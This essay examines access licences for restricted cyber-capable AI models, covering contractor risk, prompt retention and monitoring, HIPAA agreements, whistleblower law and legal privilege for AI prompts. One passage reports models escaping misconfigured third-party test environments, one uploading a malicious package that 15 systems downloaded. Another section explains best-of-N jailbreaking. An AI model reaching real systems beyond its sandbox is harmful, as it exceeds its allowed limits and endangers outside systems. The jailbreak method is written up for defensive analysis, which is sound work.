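US health-privacy law combines contracts with direct legal duties. Since 2013, a subcontractor that handles patients' records for a hospital's supplier has had to sign a contract protecting the records, and it also answers directly to the federal government. The same approach would suit access licences. Contracts would set out the details of each job, and the law would cover the few people who knowingly break them. Neither would work well against a company abroad whose government refused to cooperate, so the firm's strongest power over that company would still be to withhold access.

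### When the licence holder does not check

On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet aircraft caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet had hired SabreTech to maintain some of its other aircraft. SabreTech's mechanics removed old oxygen generators, which supply passengers' masks and become extremely hot when they operate. The generators needed plastic safety caps before anyone moved them.

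The mechanics did not fit the caps, but some of them signed work cards saying they had. SabreTech then packed the generators in boxes, labelled them as empty oxygen canisters and returned them to ValuJet. ValuJet loaded them as cargo on Flight 592, although the airline was not authorised to carry hazardous materials.

In its 1997 findings, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed SabreTech for how it had prepared and labelled the generators, and ValuJet for failing to oversee its maintenance contractor. It also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. Under FAA rules, an airline that hires others to do its maintenance remains responsible for the condition of its aircraft.

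ValuJet's contractor, SabreTech, used contractors of its own. William Langewiesche reports in *The Lessons of ValuJet 592* (1998) that about three-quarters of the people on the project were temporary workers from other companies. ValuJet had a contract with SabreTech and a stack of signed cards, but nobody from the airline had looked in the boxes.

A jury later convicted SabreTech of several offences. An appeals court overturned all the convictions except one, for the company's failure to train its staff properly. The case shows that a licence holder should not rely much on punishment after an accident, even when a regulator has authority over the contractor.

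The testing firm could make the same mistake by relying on a weekly form in which the company abroad confirms that its agents stayed within Schedule A. The company's employees might sign the form because it was due. A better check would be for one of the firm's managers to choose a running agent, ask the company to stop it and time how long that takes.

Anthropic has begun to require checks of this kind from the outside companies that test its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models reached real computer systems because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. In one, 15 systems downloaded a malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded, according to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests for about a month.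 Evaluators must now use sealed test environments, try to break out of them before a test and monitor the models continuously.

These duties are better than a general promise to take care, because Anthropic can check whether an evaluator has met them. Anthropic should make some of the checks itself, because an evaluator that has misconfigured its environment may also misjudge how secure that environment is.

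### How much risk contractors add

An invented calculation shows why developers should care about contractors even if few of them are dishonest. Suppose 200 organisations hold access licences and each has 25 users. If each user has a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing the model in a year, the developer should expect five incidents:

200 × 25 × 0.001 = 5

Now suppose each organisation also gives access to ten contractors, each with a 0.3 per cent chance of misuse. They add six more:

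200 × 10 × 0.003 = 6

Contractors make up 2,000 of the 7,000 users, or 29 per cent, but cause 55 per cent of the incidents. This assumes that contractors cause incidents at a higher rate than employees. The assumption is plausible because contractors may work out of a manager's sight, serve several clients and change jobs more often, but real contractors may be as careful as employees.

The calculation also shows what different measures would achieve:

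| Arrangement | Expected incidents per year |
|---|---|
| Employees only | 5 |
| Employees and ten contractors at each organisation | 11 |
| Half as many contractors | 8 |
| Ten contractors, with supervision that halves their rate of misuse | 8 |
| Half as many contractors, and half their rate of misuse | 6.5 |
| Ten contractors, each of whom brings in one subcontractor with the same rate | 17 |

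Removing a contractor's access is often the measure that takes the least effort, because nobody then has to supervise how the contractor uses it. Allowing each contractor to bring in one more person does the most damage of any change in the table.

A single organisation with 25 employees and ten contractors should expect 0.055 incidents a year, or one about every 18 years. Its managers could honestly conclude that contractors have never caused trouble and that audits waste money. The developer would see 11 incidents a year across all its customers, so it has to be the one to insist on the audits.

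The total also treats each person's conduct as independent, but one vendor may supply workers to many organisations. A weak login system at that vendor could expose dozens of them at once. A developer should therefore ask licence holders which contractors they use, and inspect any contractor that many of them share.

For the hospital job, the testing firm could name its two freelancers, give them its own computers and supervise them like employees. It has less reason to give access to the company abroad. The firm's own testers could run the restricted model and send the company only the findings it needs, which the company could check with ordinary tools. The work would take longer, but the firm would not be responsible for agents running in an office that none of its managers has visited.

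## Monitoring use and keeping information confidential

A developer that issues an access licence wants to know how people use the model, but the licence holder often has a duty of confidentiality to clients, patients or an employer. Suppose a tester at the invented firm pastes part of the hospital's network records into a prompt. The developer may need to read that text to tell a lawful test from an attack, but the firm has promised the hospital that outsiders will not see it.

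### Why developers want to keep prompts

A filter that checks each request separately can miss an attack spread over many of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Suppose each variation has a 1 per cent chance of success. After 400 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is:

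1 − 0.99<sup>400</sup> ≈ 98 per cent

If the developer tracks the attempts and closes the account after 20, the chance falls to 18 per cent. This assumes the attempts are independent and come from one account. An attacker with several accounts would have a higher chance, so the developer also has a reason to compare accounts.

A developer can count blocked requests without storing them. But a person or program has to read the requests to tell whether someone with 20 blocked requests is a criminal or a penetration tester whose ordinary work sets off the filters.

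Stored content also lets a developer investigate later. The contractors who misused Claude Mythos Preview in the spring had access for about two weeks. When Anthropic received the tip, a 30-day record would have held all of their activity, while a seven-day record would have held only the second half.

Some monitoring protects the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that thieves have used logins stolen from business customers, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

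### What the two companies require

Many business customers used to have zero data retention, meaning the developer kept no record of their prompts and outputs. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended this for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, and began keeping prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days. When the rule took effect, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, blocked requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from customers who had not agreed to share data with Anthropic. The retention rule also applies to everyone enrolled in the Cyber Verification Program, including people who use only Opus and Sonnet models.

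Customers in regulated industries objected, and Anthropic granted a temporary exemption. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business. The exemption also applies to their internal use of every model in the verification programme. Work for a client counts as external use, so the exemption does not appear to cover the testing firm's job at the hospital. It could cover the same test if the hospital had its own approval and exemption and its own staff ran the model.

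Anthropic planned to introduce a longer-term solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026. Under this system, the customer stores the records in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated systems search them for misuse.

Customers in OpenAI's trusted access programme have to apply separately for zero data retention. Without it, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across many requests without showing the content to its staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's logging requirement, but Anthropic's new service has since made the two companies' approaches more similar.

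| Arrangement | Where prompts and outputs stay | What the developer's staff can read | Who investigates an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Flagged conversations | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | Nothing, if the customer chooses fully automated review | The customer |
| OpenAI, default | With OpenAI | Logged content | OpenAI |
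| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The type and severity of an alert | The customer, though OpenAI can still take action |

OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, even if the customer has zero data retention. It can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. Its staff may then read that customer's flagged content if they need to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

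### Designing the record

The developer and the licence holder have to decide what to record, how long to keep it, who holds it and who may read it. A full record of prompts and outputs makes misuse easiest to detect, but it also exposes the most confidential information. An activity log with details such as the user, the time, the job number and the systems the agent contacted exposes less. It would show that an agent entered a supplier's billing system, but probably not whether the tester had told it to.

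The testing firm could delete prompts and outputs after 30 days and keep the record of actions for three years, the period it asked of the company abroad. Even the record of actions needs protection, because a network address may be enough to identify the hospital.

Keeping prompt records for longer helps detect slower attacks, but it also exposes more data if the records are stolen. If the firm sends 100 sensitive prompts a day, a 30-day record holds 3,000 of them at any time and a 90-day record holds 9,000. If an attacker spread a campaign over three months, the 30-day record would hold only the last third of it by the end.

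Keeping the record with the customer protects secrecy, but it also leaves the customer to investigate itself. If a manager at the customer ordered an illegal job, the alert might go to that manager. OpenAI's design partly addresses this. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act. The customer can then share the underlying content if it wants to appeal. According to Anthropic's announcement, its alerts go directly to the customer, which makes them easier for a dishonest customer to ignore.

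A developer could also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's record. This is a short code computed from the text, which changes if anyone alters the text but does not reveal its contents. In an investigation, the developer could use the fingerprint to check that the customer had handed over the original record. The customer could still refuse to hand it over, so the licence would need a term allowing suspension in that case.

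Customer-held records also cost money and staff time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that the customer must provide staff to handle the alerts. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. These companies already have people to answer alerts at night, whereas the testing firm has three managers.

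By default, nobody at Anthropic can normally read a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited cases, such as after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. This protects most customers fairly well, but probably protects a testing firm less, because a tester's prompts look like an attacker's and are more likely to be flagged.

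As a compromise, an outside reviewer bound by professional secrecy could read flagged conversations and tell the developer only whether they broke the rules. This would be slower than review by the developer's own staff, and someone would have to pay for it, but the developer would get an independent answer without receiving the hospital's data.

### What lawyers have to tell their clients

Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's model rules forbids lawyers to reveal information relating to a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the disclosure is implicitly authorised to carry out the work, or an exception applies. Under the exceptions, lawyers may disclose information to prevent reasonably certain death or to obey a court order, among other reasons. They must also make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure and unauthorised access. Because the rule covers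 far more than obvious secrets, even the fact that the hospital's lawyers ordered a security test could be confidential.

The association applied this rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion requires informed consent before a lawyer puts a client's information into a "self-learning" tool, because what one person types may later appear in an answer to someone else. The lawyer has to explain why the tool would help, what information would go into it and how others might use that information against the client. A standard sentence in the client contract is not enough. The opinion also tells lawyers to read a tool's terms, or consult someone who has, to find out who can see what they enter.

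Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains its models on business customers' data without permission, so the strict rule on self-learning tools may not apply. But a reviewer at Anthropic who opens a flagged conversation is still an outsider reading a client's information. The hospital's lawyers would be wise to ask for consent anyway, in words such as these:

> The testing firm will use an AI model that Anthropic runs. Anthropic keeps the firm's inputs and the model's answers for 30 days. If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation as dangerous, it may keep the conversation for longer and its reviewers may read it. The firm will try to remove patients' details before entering anything, but some may get through. Without the model, the test will take longer and may miss weaknesses.

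The hospital can then refuse, or agree only to the parts of the test that do not involve patients' records. The lawyers must also supervise the testing firm, since Rule 5.3 extends their duties to outside help. Whether the prompts and logs are privileged is a separate question.

A later, more detailed guide by the Illinois ARDC, the agency that regulates lawyers in Illinois, covers law firms that run an AI model themselves. It recommends encryption, logs, alerts, an incident response plan, and verified deletion of data the firm no longer needs. It also gives non-binding examples of how to decide which kinds of information a system is secure enough to handle.

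A law firm that cannot accept retention could take this route with an open-weight model. No developer would see the firm's prompts, so none would notice if an employee misused the model. Storing a restricted model's logs in the firm's own cloud account would give the firm many of the same duties.

### Patients' records

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires a contract called a "business associate agreement" to protect patients' records. In the example, the hospital would need one with its lawyers, the lawyers would need one with the testing firm, and the testing firm would need one with the developer.

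Signing the agreement is not enough, because it applies only to certain products and settings. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* shows how easily a customer could choose the wrong one:

| How the firm uses Claude directly from Anthropic | Restricted models can work | Agreement covers patients' records |
|---|---|---|
| API account set up for HIPAA, without Claude Code | Yes | Yes |
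| Claude Code on an ordinary API account, 30-day retention | Yes | No |
| Claude Code on an ordinary API account, zero data retention | No, unless Anthropic authorises it | Yes |
| Claude Code run locally on an Enterprise plan, with HIPAA settings | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary account with 30-day retention is the most dangerous choice because the model works normally, so a tester might not realise that the agreement does not cover the patients' data.

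OpenAI's healthcare agreement can cover retained data once OpenAI has set up the customer's account for it, but it does not cover live web searches. An agent that searched the web for an error message containing a patient's name could therefore send patient data where the agreement does not apply.

The firm can avoid most of these problems by keeping real records out of the model. Before the test, the hospital could add a fake patient to its database. If the agent retrieves that record, the firm has shown that an intruder could reach the database, and the agent can stop.

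The firm could instead let the agent read real records and use a filter to remove names before the records leave its computers. But if the agent reads 10,000 records and the filter misses 1 per cent, 100 patients' details will reach the developer. Blocking the agent from opening real records would be better, even though the firm would then learn less from the test about what an intruder could copy.

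### When the developer imposes secrecy

In April 2026, Anthropic's agreements with its Project Glasswing partners limited what the partners could tell others about their findings. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) reproduces the letter in full. He argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller hospitals that rely on similar software. He also wanted OpenAI to allow such warnings in its own programme.

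Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that partners may now share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, regulators, software maintainers, the media and the public. They must follow responsible disclosure norms, which usually means giving a software maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it. The new terms were broader than Gottheimer's request, which concerned trusted organisations and government agencies.

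Gottheimer and Anthropic disagree about who asked for secrecy. Gottheimer said Anthropic had required partners to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic said there was never a specific agreement of that kind, and that the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared attackers would target them. Both accounts could be partly true, since the partners' request became a term in Anthropic's contracts.

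It is also unclear how much the letter influenced the change. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Gottheimer released the letter on 18 May, days after Anthropic had begun telling partners about the change. His office presents the change as a response to the letter, and he may have sent the letter before releasing it publicly.

The original terms were in force for about five weeks. If an equivalent open model arrives four to seven months after a closed one, those five weeks were between a sixth and just under a third of the defenders' head start. Software makers could still release fixes despite the secrecy, as Mozilla did for Firefox on 21 April. The secrecy mattered more for organisations that needed a warning before a fix was ready, or that had to change their own settings.

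Anthropic's new terms do not release the testing firm from its duties to its client. Suppose the client is a hospital, and the model finds a flaw in its patient-record software, which 50 other hospitals also use. Anthropic would let the firm warn them, but the flaw is also information about the client's network. The firm should get the client's permission in advance to report flaws to the software's maker without naming the hospital. If the maker did not act within a set time, the firm could warn the other hospitals directly.

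### Reporting danger despite a confidentiality agreement

A confidentiality agreement can also discourage workers from reporting danger to the authorities. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, limits such agreements at companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to the text on FindLaw, these developers may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and may not punish an employee who does.

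The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The threshold for such a risk is the same as in the FRONTIER Act. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

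The protection has large gaps. A definition on FindLaw limits covered employees to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could cover most people who work on security or only a small safety team. It adds that a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An engineer who learned that criminals were directing a model's cyberattacks on hospitals could not rely on that ground. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages.

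SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts covered them and board members, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. A bill analysis by the California Legislature confirms that lawmakers took them out. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* reports that the law also excludes consultants and external auditors. The people best placed to notice the misuse of Mythos Preview in April worked for Anthropic's vendors, so SB 53 would not have protected them if they had reported it.

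New York's RAISE Act mainly concerns developers' safety plans and incident reports. Fisher Phillips' *New Laws for New York Employers in the New Year* describes it as "watered down" after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it in December 2025. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, an older statute, gives workers broader protection. It covers employees and individual contractors of any employer. A worker can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law and only one person is at risk.

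The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover contractors. It was introduced on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025) and was still in committee in June 2026 (LegisLetter, *S. 1792*). A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double the lost pay. The bill defines employers to include almost any business that pays someone for work, so it could cover the testing firm as well as OpenAI. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, argues that non-disclosure agreements discourage workers from reporting (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets unless it passes first.

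| Law | Whose workers | Contractors | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers above the computing threshold | No | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employer in the state | No | Violations of law |
| New York's section 740 | Any employer in the state | Yes, if they are individuals | Violations of law and specific dangers to the public |
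| Federal bill, not in force | Nearly any business | Yes | AI security vulnerabilities and violations |

A 2016 federal law protects contractors throughout the United States from being sued under trade-secret law for reporting a suspected violation in confidence to an official or a lawyer. But it does not stop a company from ending their contracts.

Suppose one of the firm's freelancers discovers that a manager has run the restricted model against a company that never agreed to a test. In New York, the freelancer could report this to a public body and claim protection from retaliation. California's general whistleblower law would protect one of the 12 testers who made the same report, but not the freelancer.

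Neither state's law clearly protects someone who tells only the developer, although the developer could stop the misuse within minutes. An access licence should therefore forbid licence holders from punishing staff or contractors who report misuse to the developer in good faith. Such a report could give the account, the time and the job number, which would be enough for the developer to suspend access without learning anything about the hospital's patients.

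## Protecting legal privilege

If patients sue the hospital over the breach, their lawyers will probably ask for the testing firm's report, its prompts and its agents' logs. Under American law, attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine may protect these records where confidentiality alone would not. The hospital could lose either protection because of how it hires the firm or how the firm uses the model.

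### What the two protections cover

Attorney-client privilege covers a communication between a client and a lawyer if its purpose is to get or give legal advice and the client intends to keep it confidential and does so. The privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly to their lawyers. Telling a third party usually ends it, because a client who repeats the conversation to an outsider evidently did not need secrecy. If the hospital's lawyers email its director that slow patching is the weakest point in its defence, and the director forwards the email to a software supplier, the patients can probably obtain it.

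Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. It stops one side from building its case from the other side's preparation, so disclosure ends the protection only if it is made to an opponent or is likely to reach one. The hospital's lawyers could show its insurer their notes on a witness without losing the protection.

Work-product protection is also weaker because an opponent can obtain factual material by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. But courts almost never order a lawyer to hand over opinions and legal theories, according to Borden's *Generative AI, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026).

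Neither protection covers the underlying facts. The patients can ask the hospital's network administrator when a server last received an update, even if the administrator has already told the lawyers.

### Whether prompts are privileged

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned in 2025 that federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. He used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on what the government might charge and how he could defend himself. He later shared the reports with his lawyers, who had not asked him to use Claude. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. His lawyers claimed that the documents were protected by both attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine.

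The trial judge refused both. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) reasoned that Heppner's exchanges with Claude were not communications between a client and a lawyer, because Claude is not a lawyer. They were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' inputs and to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found the question of purpose closer, but decided it against Heppner because the lawyers had not directed the work and Claude disclaimed giving legal advice. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

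Heppner had also given Claude information from his lawyers. Rakoff held that even if it had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This part of the ruling matters most to the testing firm, because a tester might paste the lawyers' instructions into a prompt to save time.

The work-product claim failed because Heppner had not prepared the documents at his lawyers' request and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

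A week earlier, a judge in Michigan had protected another AI user, Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in a discrimination suit against her former employer. The employer demanded everything about her use of AI. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, rejected the demand because it came too late. In the alternative, he held that work-product protection applied and that using ChatGPT had not ended it. He reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so Warner had not disclosed anything to an opponent. He did not decide whether attorney-client privilege covered her AI materials, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out.

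In March a Colorado judge followed Warner in another case brought by someone without a lawyer. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, compared an AI service to Gmail, whose users keep some privacy even though Google stores their messages. But she ordered the plaintiff to name the AI tool he had used with his opponent's confidential information, because the name revealed nothing about his strategy.

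Dominguez Braswell distinguished Heppner's case partly because it was criminal, whereas the civil rule expressly protects documents that a party prepares. The text of the rule supports her. But Rakoff also rejected the reasoning of an earlier civil case, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had protected a party's own documents without requiring a lawyer's direction. A hospital manager who asked a chatbot about the patients' claims could still lose before a judge who agreed with Rakoff.

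According to Borden, no federal appeals court had settled the main questions by the end of July. State courts have begun to rule on them too. Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* reports that a New York court adopted the Colorado judge's approach to waiver in June. A&O Shearman's *Legal Privilege In The Age Of AI* (2026) describes two more cases. A Texas business court held that uploading work product to ChatGPT did not end its protection, but ordered disclosure of everything that was not work product, including documents marked "Confidential". In Delaware, a chief executive had used ChatGPT to plan how to avoid a $250 million payment to the sellers of a company. The court found that the plan was not privileged, although it contained legal analysis, and treated his deletion of the chat logs as a sign of bad faith.

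A restricted model on a business account would give the testing firm a better argument for confidentiality than Heppner had with a free public account, because the developer does not train on business customers' prompts by default. But reviewers may still read flagged prompts, and none of these judges had to decide whether that leaves the prompts confidential enough. Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026) advises that business terms can support a claim of confidentiality but do not create either protection by themselves. The firm should assume that its prompts have work-product protection at best.

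### How a party can expose its own prompts

Lawyers' prompts have strong protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal court treated the prompts that lawyers had used to test ChatGPT as a record of their opinions. But a party that relies on an AI investigation in court may have to disclose much more of it. Music publishers suing Anthropic planned to have witnesses testify that ordinary prompts could make Claude reproduce song lyrics. According to Borden, the court ordered the publishers to produce all the prompts and outputs that their investigators and witnesses had used after the lawsuit began, including unfavourable ones. If the hospital told a court that the restricted model had failed to break into its network, the patients could likewise ask for every run in which the model had succeeded.

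Expert witnesses have less protection still. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports on an environmental group's lawsuit against Shell over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. The group's expert and her research assistant used an OpenAI model to select documents for her to read, but kept no complete record of the prompts. In November 2026 a judge upheld an order to disclose, by 18 December, any prompts her team had used in producing her report. He reasoned that prompts used to choose an expert's documents are part of the basis for her opinions. If one of the firm's testers will testify, the hospital should expect to hand over that tester's prompts.

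AI agents create another difficulty when a court has issued a protective order, which limits what the parties may do with confidential documents they receive from each other. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb, gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his drive. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a Kansas judge disagreed on 2 December. She held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files, and that Tillman should first have certified the agent's safeguards in writing.

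The Colorado order allows a party to enter confidential information only if the AI provider's contract forbids "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model". A judge could read this as a ban on storage for training or as a ban on all storage. On the stricter reading, using a model whose developer keeps the usual 30-day record would break the order. The hospital's lawyers should ask the judge to approve the developer's terms before they use a restricted model on documents from the patients.

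### Contractors who work for the lawyers

Louis Kovel was an accountant at a law firm that specialised in tax. When a grand jury asked him about a client's affairs, he refused to answer, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court set aside the sentence and sent the case back for further hearing.

The court compared the accountant to an interpreter. If a lawyer needs an interpreter to understand a client who speaks only a foreign language, the interpreter's presence does not end the privilege. An accountant can do the same job when a client's story involves complicated accounts. But the client must be seeking the lawyer's advice. If the client wants only the accountant's advice, there is no privilege, even if the lawyer pays the accountant.

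A tester resembles Kovel when explaining network records to the hospital's lawyers so that they can advise on its liability, but not when telling the hospital which server to repair. The same reasoning might one day cover the model itself. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional working as their agent. Rakoff did not have to decide the point, so lawyers cannot rely on his suggestion.

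The Capital One ruling of 2020 shows how easily a breach report can fall outside these protections. In July 2019 the bank learned that an intruder had taken data about roughly 100 million people in the United States. It already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, to help with such incidents. The bank's outside lawyers then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same services on the same payment terms, except that Mandiant would report to the lawyers. When customers sued, the bank claimed work-product protection for Mandiant's report. A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to produce it, and a district judge upheld the order a month later.

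The magistrate accepted that the bank had good reason to expect lawsuits, but the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without that prospect. A large bank has to find out how an intruder got in, whether or not anyone sues. The bank had first paid Mandiant from a fund it labelled "Business Critical", and it gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. These facts suggested that the report had an ordinary business purpose, and the lawyers' involvement did not change that.

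Other companies have protected their reports by running separate investigations for business and legal purposes. After its breach in 2013, the retailer Target had one team investigate for business reasons and another help its lawyers, and a Minnesota court protected most of the second team's work in 2015. But the investigations have to be separate in practice. In 2021 a court in Washington, DC, ordered the law firm Clark Hill to hand over a report on a breach of its own network. Clark Hill said it had run two investigations, but the court found little sign that the business one had produced findings of its own.

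Warner's employer also kept two internal reports secret. Patti read them privately, considered sworn statements from the company's lawyers and decided that the company had prepared both in anticipation of litigation. The hospital could offer the same kind of evidence, but that evidence would be far more convincing if the lawyers had recorded the purpose at the start.

### Whether a licensing body can demand privileged material

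A body that issues access licences may want to read the lawyers' report to find out whether the testing firm misused a model. English and American law treat such a request differently.

In 2016 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, began investigating Grant Thornton's audit of the retailer Sports Direct. The FRC demanded documents from Sports Direct, which withheld some as privileged. The FRC argued that it would not infringe the company's privilege by reading the documents in confidence, because it was investigating the auditor. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 2020. A regulator can take privileged material only if legislation allows it expressly or by necessary implication, and the audit rules did not. But the court also held that Sports Direct could not make an existing business document privileged by attaching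 it to an email to its lawyers.

A company in England can show a regulator a privileged document for a limited purpose without losing the privilege against everyone else. Most American federal courts do not allow this. The telecoms company Qwest gave more than 220,000 pages of protected documents to two federal agencies that were investigating it, under confidentiality agreements. In 2006 an appeals court let stand an order requiring Qwest to give the same pages to investors who were suing it.

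Congress has made exceptions for some supervisors. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged information to a banking regulator in the course of supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. The law only preserves existing privilege, so it could not have saved Capital One's claim over the Mandiant report, which had no work-product protection.

Section 105(b)(5) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act goes further. It applies to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms and can discipline them. Documents that the board prepares or receives for an inspection or investigation are confidential, and people suing an audit firm generally cannot obtain them from the board. The protection also covers documents prepared specifically for the board, even if they contain no legal advice, so it can protect documents that had no protection before. It does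 not let an audit firm hide its ordinary working papers by sending copies to the board.

| | Sports Direct ruling | Section 1828(x) | Section 105(b)(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Stops a regulator from demanding privileged material without clear legal authority | Keeps an existing privilege alive after disclosure to a bank regulator | Makes inspection material unavailable in civil lawsuits |
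| Protects material that was never privileged | No | No | Yes |
| What injured people could lose | Findings the regulator might have made with the documents | The argument that disclosure ended the privilege | Evidence of failures that inspectors found |

Neither American law covers OpenAI, Anthropic or a professional body for security testers. The testing firm and OpenAI could agree by contract that sharing a document does not end its privilege, but the contract would not bind a patient who never signed it. Congress would therefore have to extend the protection to a named licensing body and make it apply in state courts, where many patients would sue.

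An access regime should combine the English limit on compulsion with a law like section 1828(x). The licensing body could demand contracts and records of accounts and agents' actions, which would usually be enough to show who used the model and on which systems. It could ask for privileged advice but not compel it, and anyone who handed it over could still claim privilege against others.

Such a law would harm injured people less than it might seem. If disclosure ended the privilege, a hospital that expected lawsuits would usually refuse to disclose its report, so neither the licensing body nor the patients would see it. Patients would lose evidence in cases where the licence holder would have disclosed the report even without this law, for example because it could not do business without the model. Publishing the licensing body's factual findings could reduce this loss. Neither protection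 would shelter deliberate crime, because courts do not protect communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud.

Copying section 105(b)(5) in full would harm the public more. Suppose an inspector found that the testing firm had no alerts and nobody on call the night its agent entered a supplier's billing system. The supplier would need that evidence to prove negligence, but could not get the inspection file. Under the same Act, the audit board may not publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm corrects them within 12 months, so a similar regime might also keep the next client from learning of the problem. Supporters would reply that firms are more open with inspectors whose files cannot be used as evidence. An access regime could get much of that benefit by protecting only the inspectors' notes and drafts, and leaving the firm's own records and the final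 findings available to courts.

### Setting up the engagement

The hospital's lawyers should separate the firm's two tasks, investigating the breach and simulating an attack. The patients' claims concern the breach, so investigating it can help the lawyers prepare a defence. The hospital would need the simulated attack to protect itself even if there were no claims, so a court would probably treat the report on it the way a court treated Capital One's report.

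One of the firm's managers and four testers could work for the lawyers, while other testers carry out the simulated attack under a contract with the hospital's security department. The lawyers' contract could include these terms:

> 1. The Lawyers engage the Firm to help them understand how the intruders entered the Hospital's network, so that they can advise on the claims they expect from patients.
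> 2. Only the people named in Schedule A (the Team) may do this work. They report to the Lawyers, who decide who else may read the Team's findings.
> 3. The Team may use the Model for tasks that the Lawyers approve in writing. The Team may not enter the Lawyers' advice, opinions or questions for witnesses into the Model, or let an agent open the folders that hold them.
> 4. The Team must tell the Hospital's security staff at once about anything they need to know to stop an intruder or repair a flaw.

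The fourth term prevents the separation from endangering patients. If the lawyers' team finds that an intruder still has a working password, the security staff need to know that night. The team can give them the account name and the affected server without sharing its analysis of who was at fault. The patients could obtain those facts in any case.

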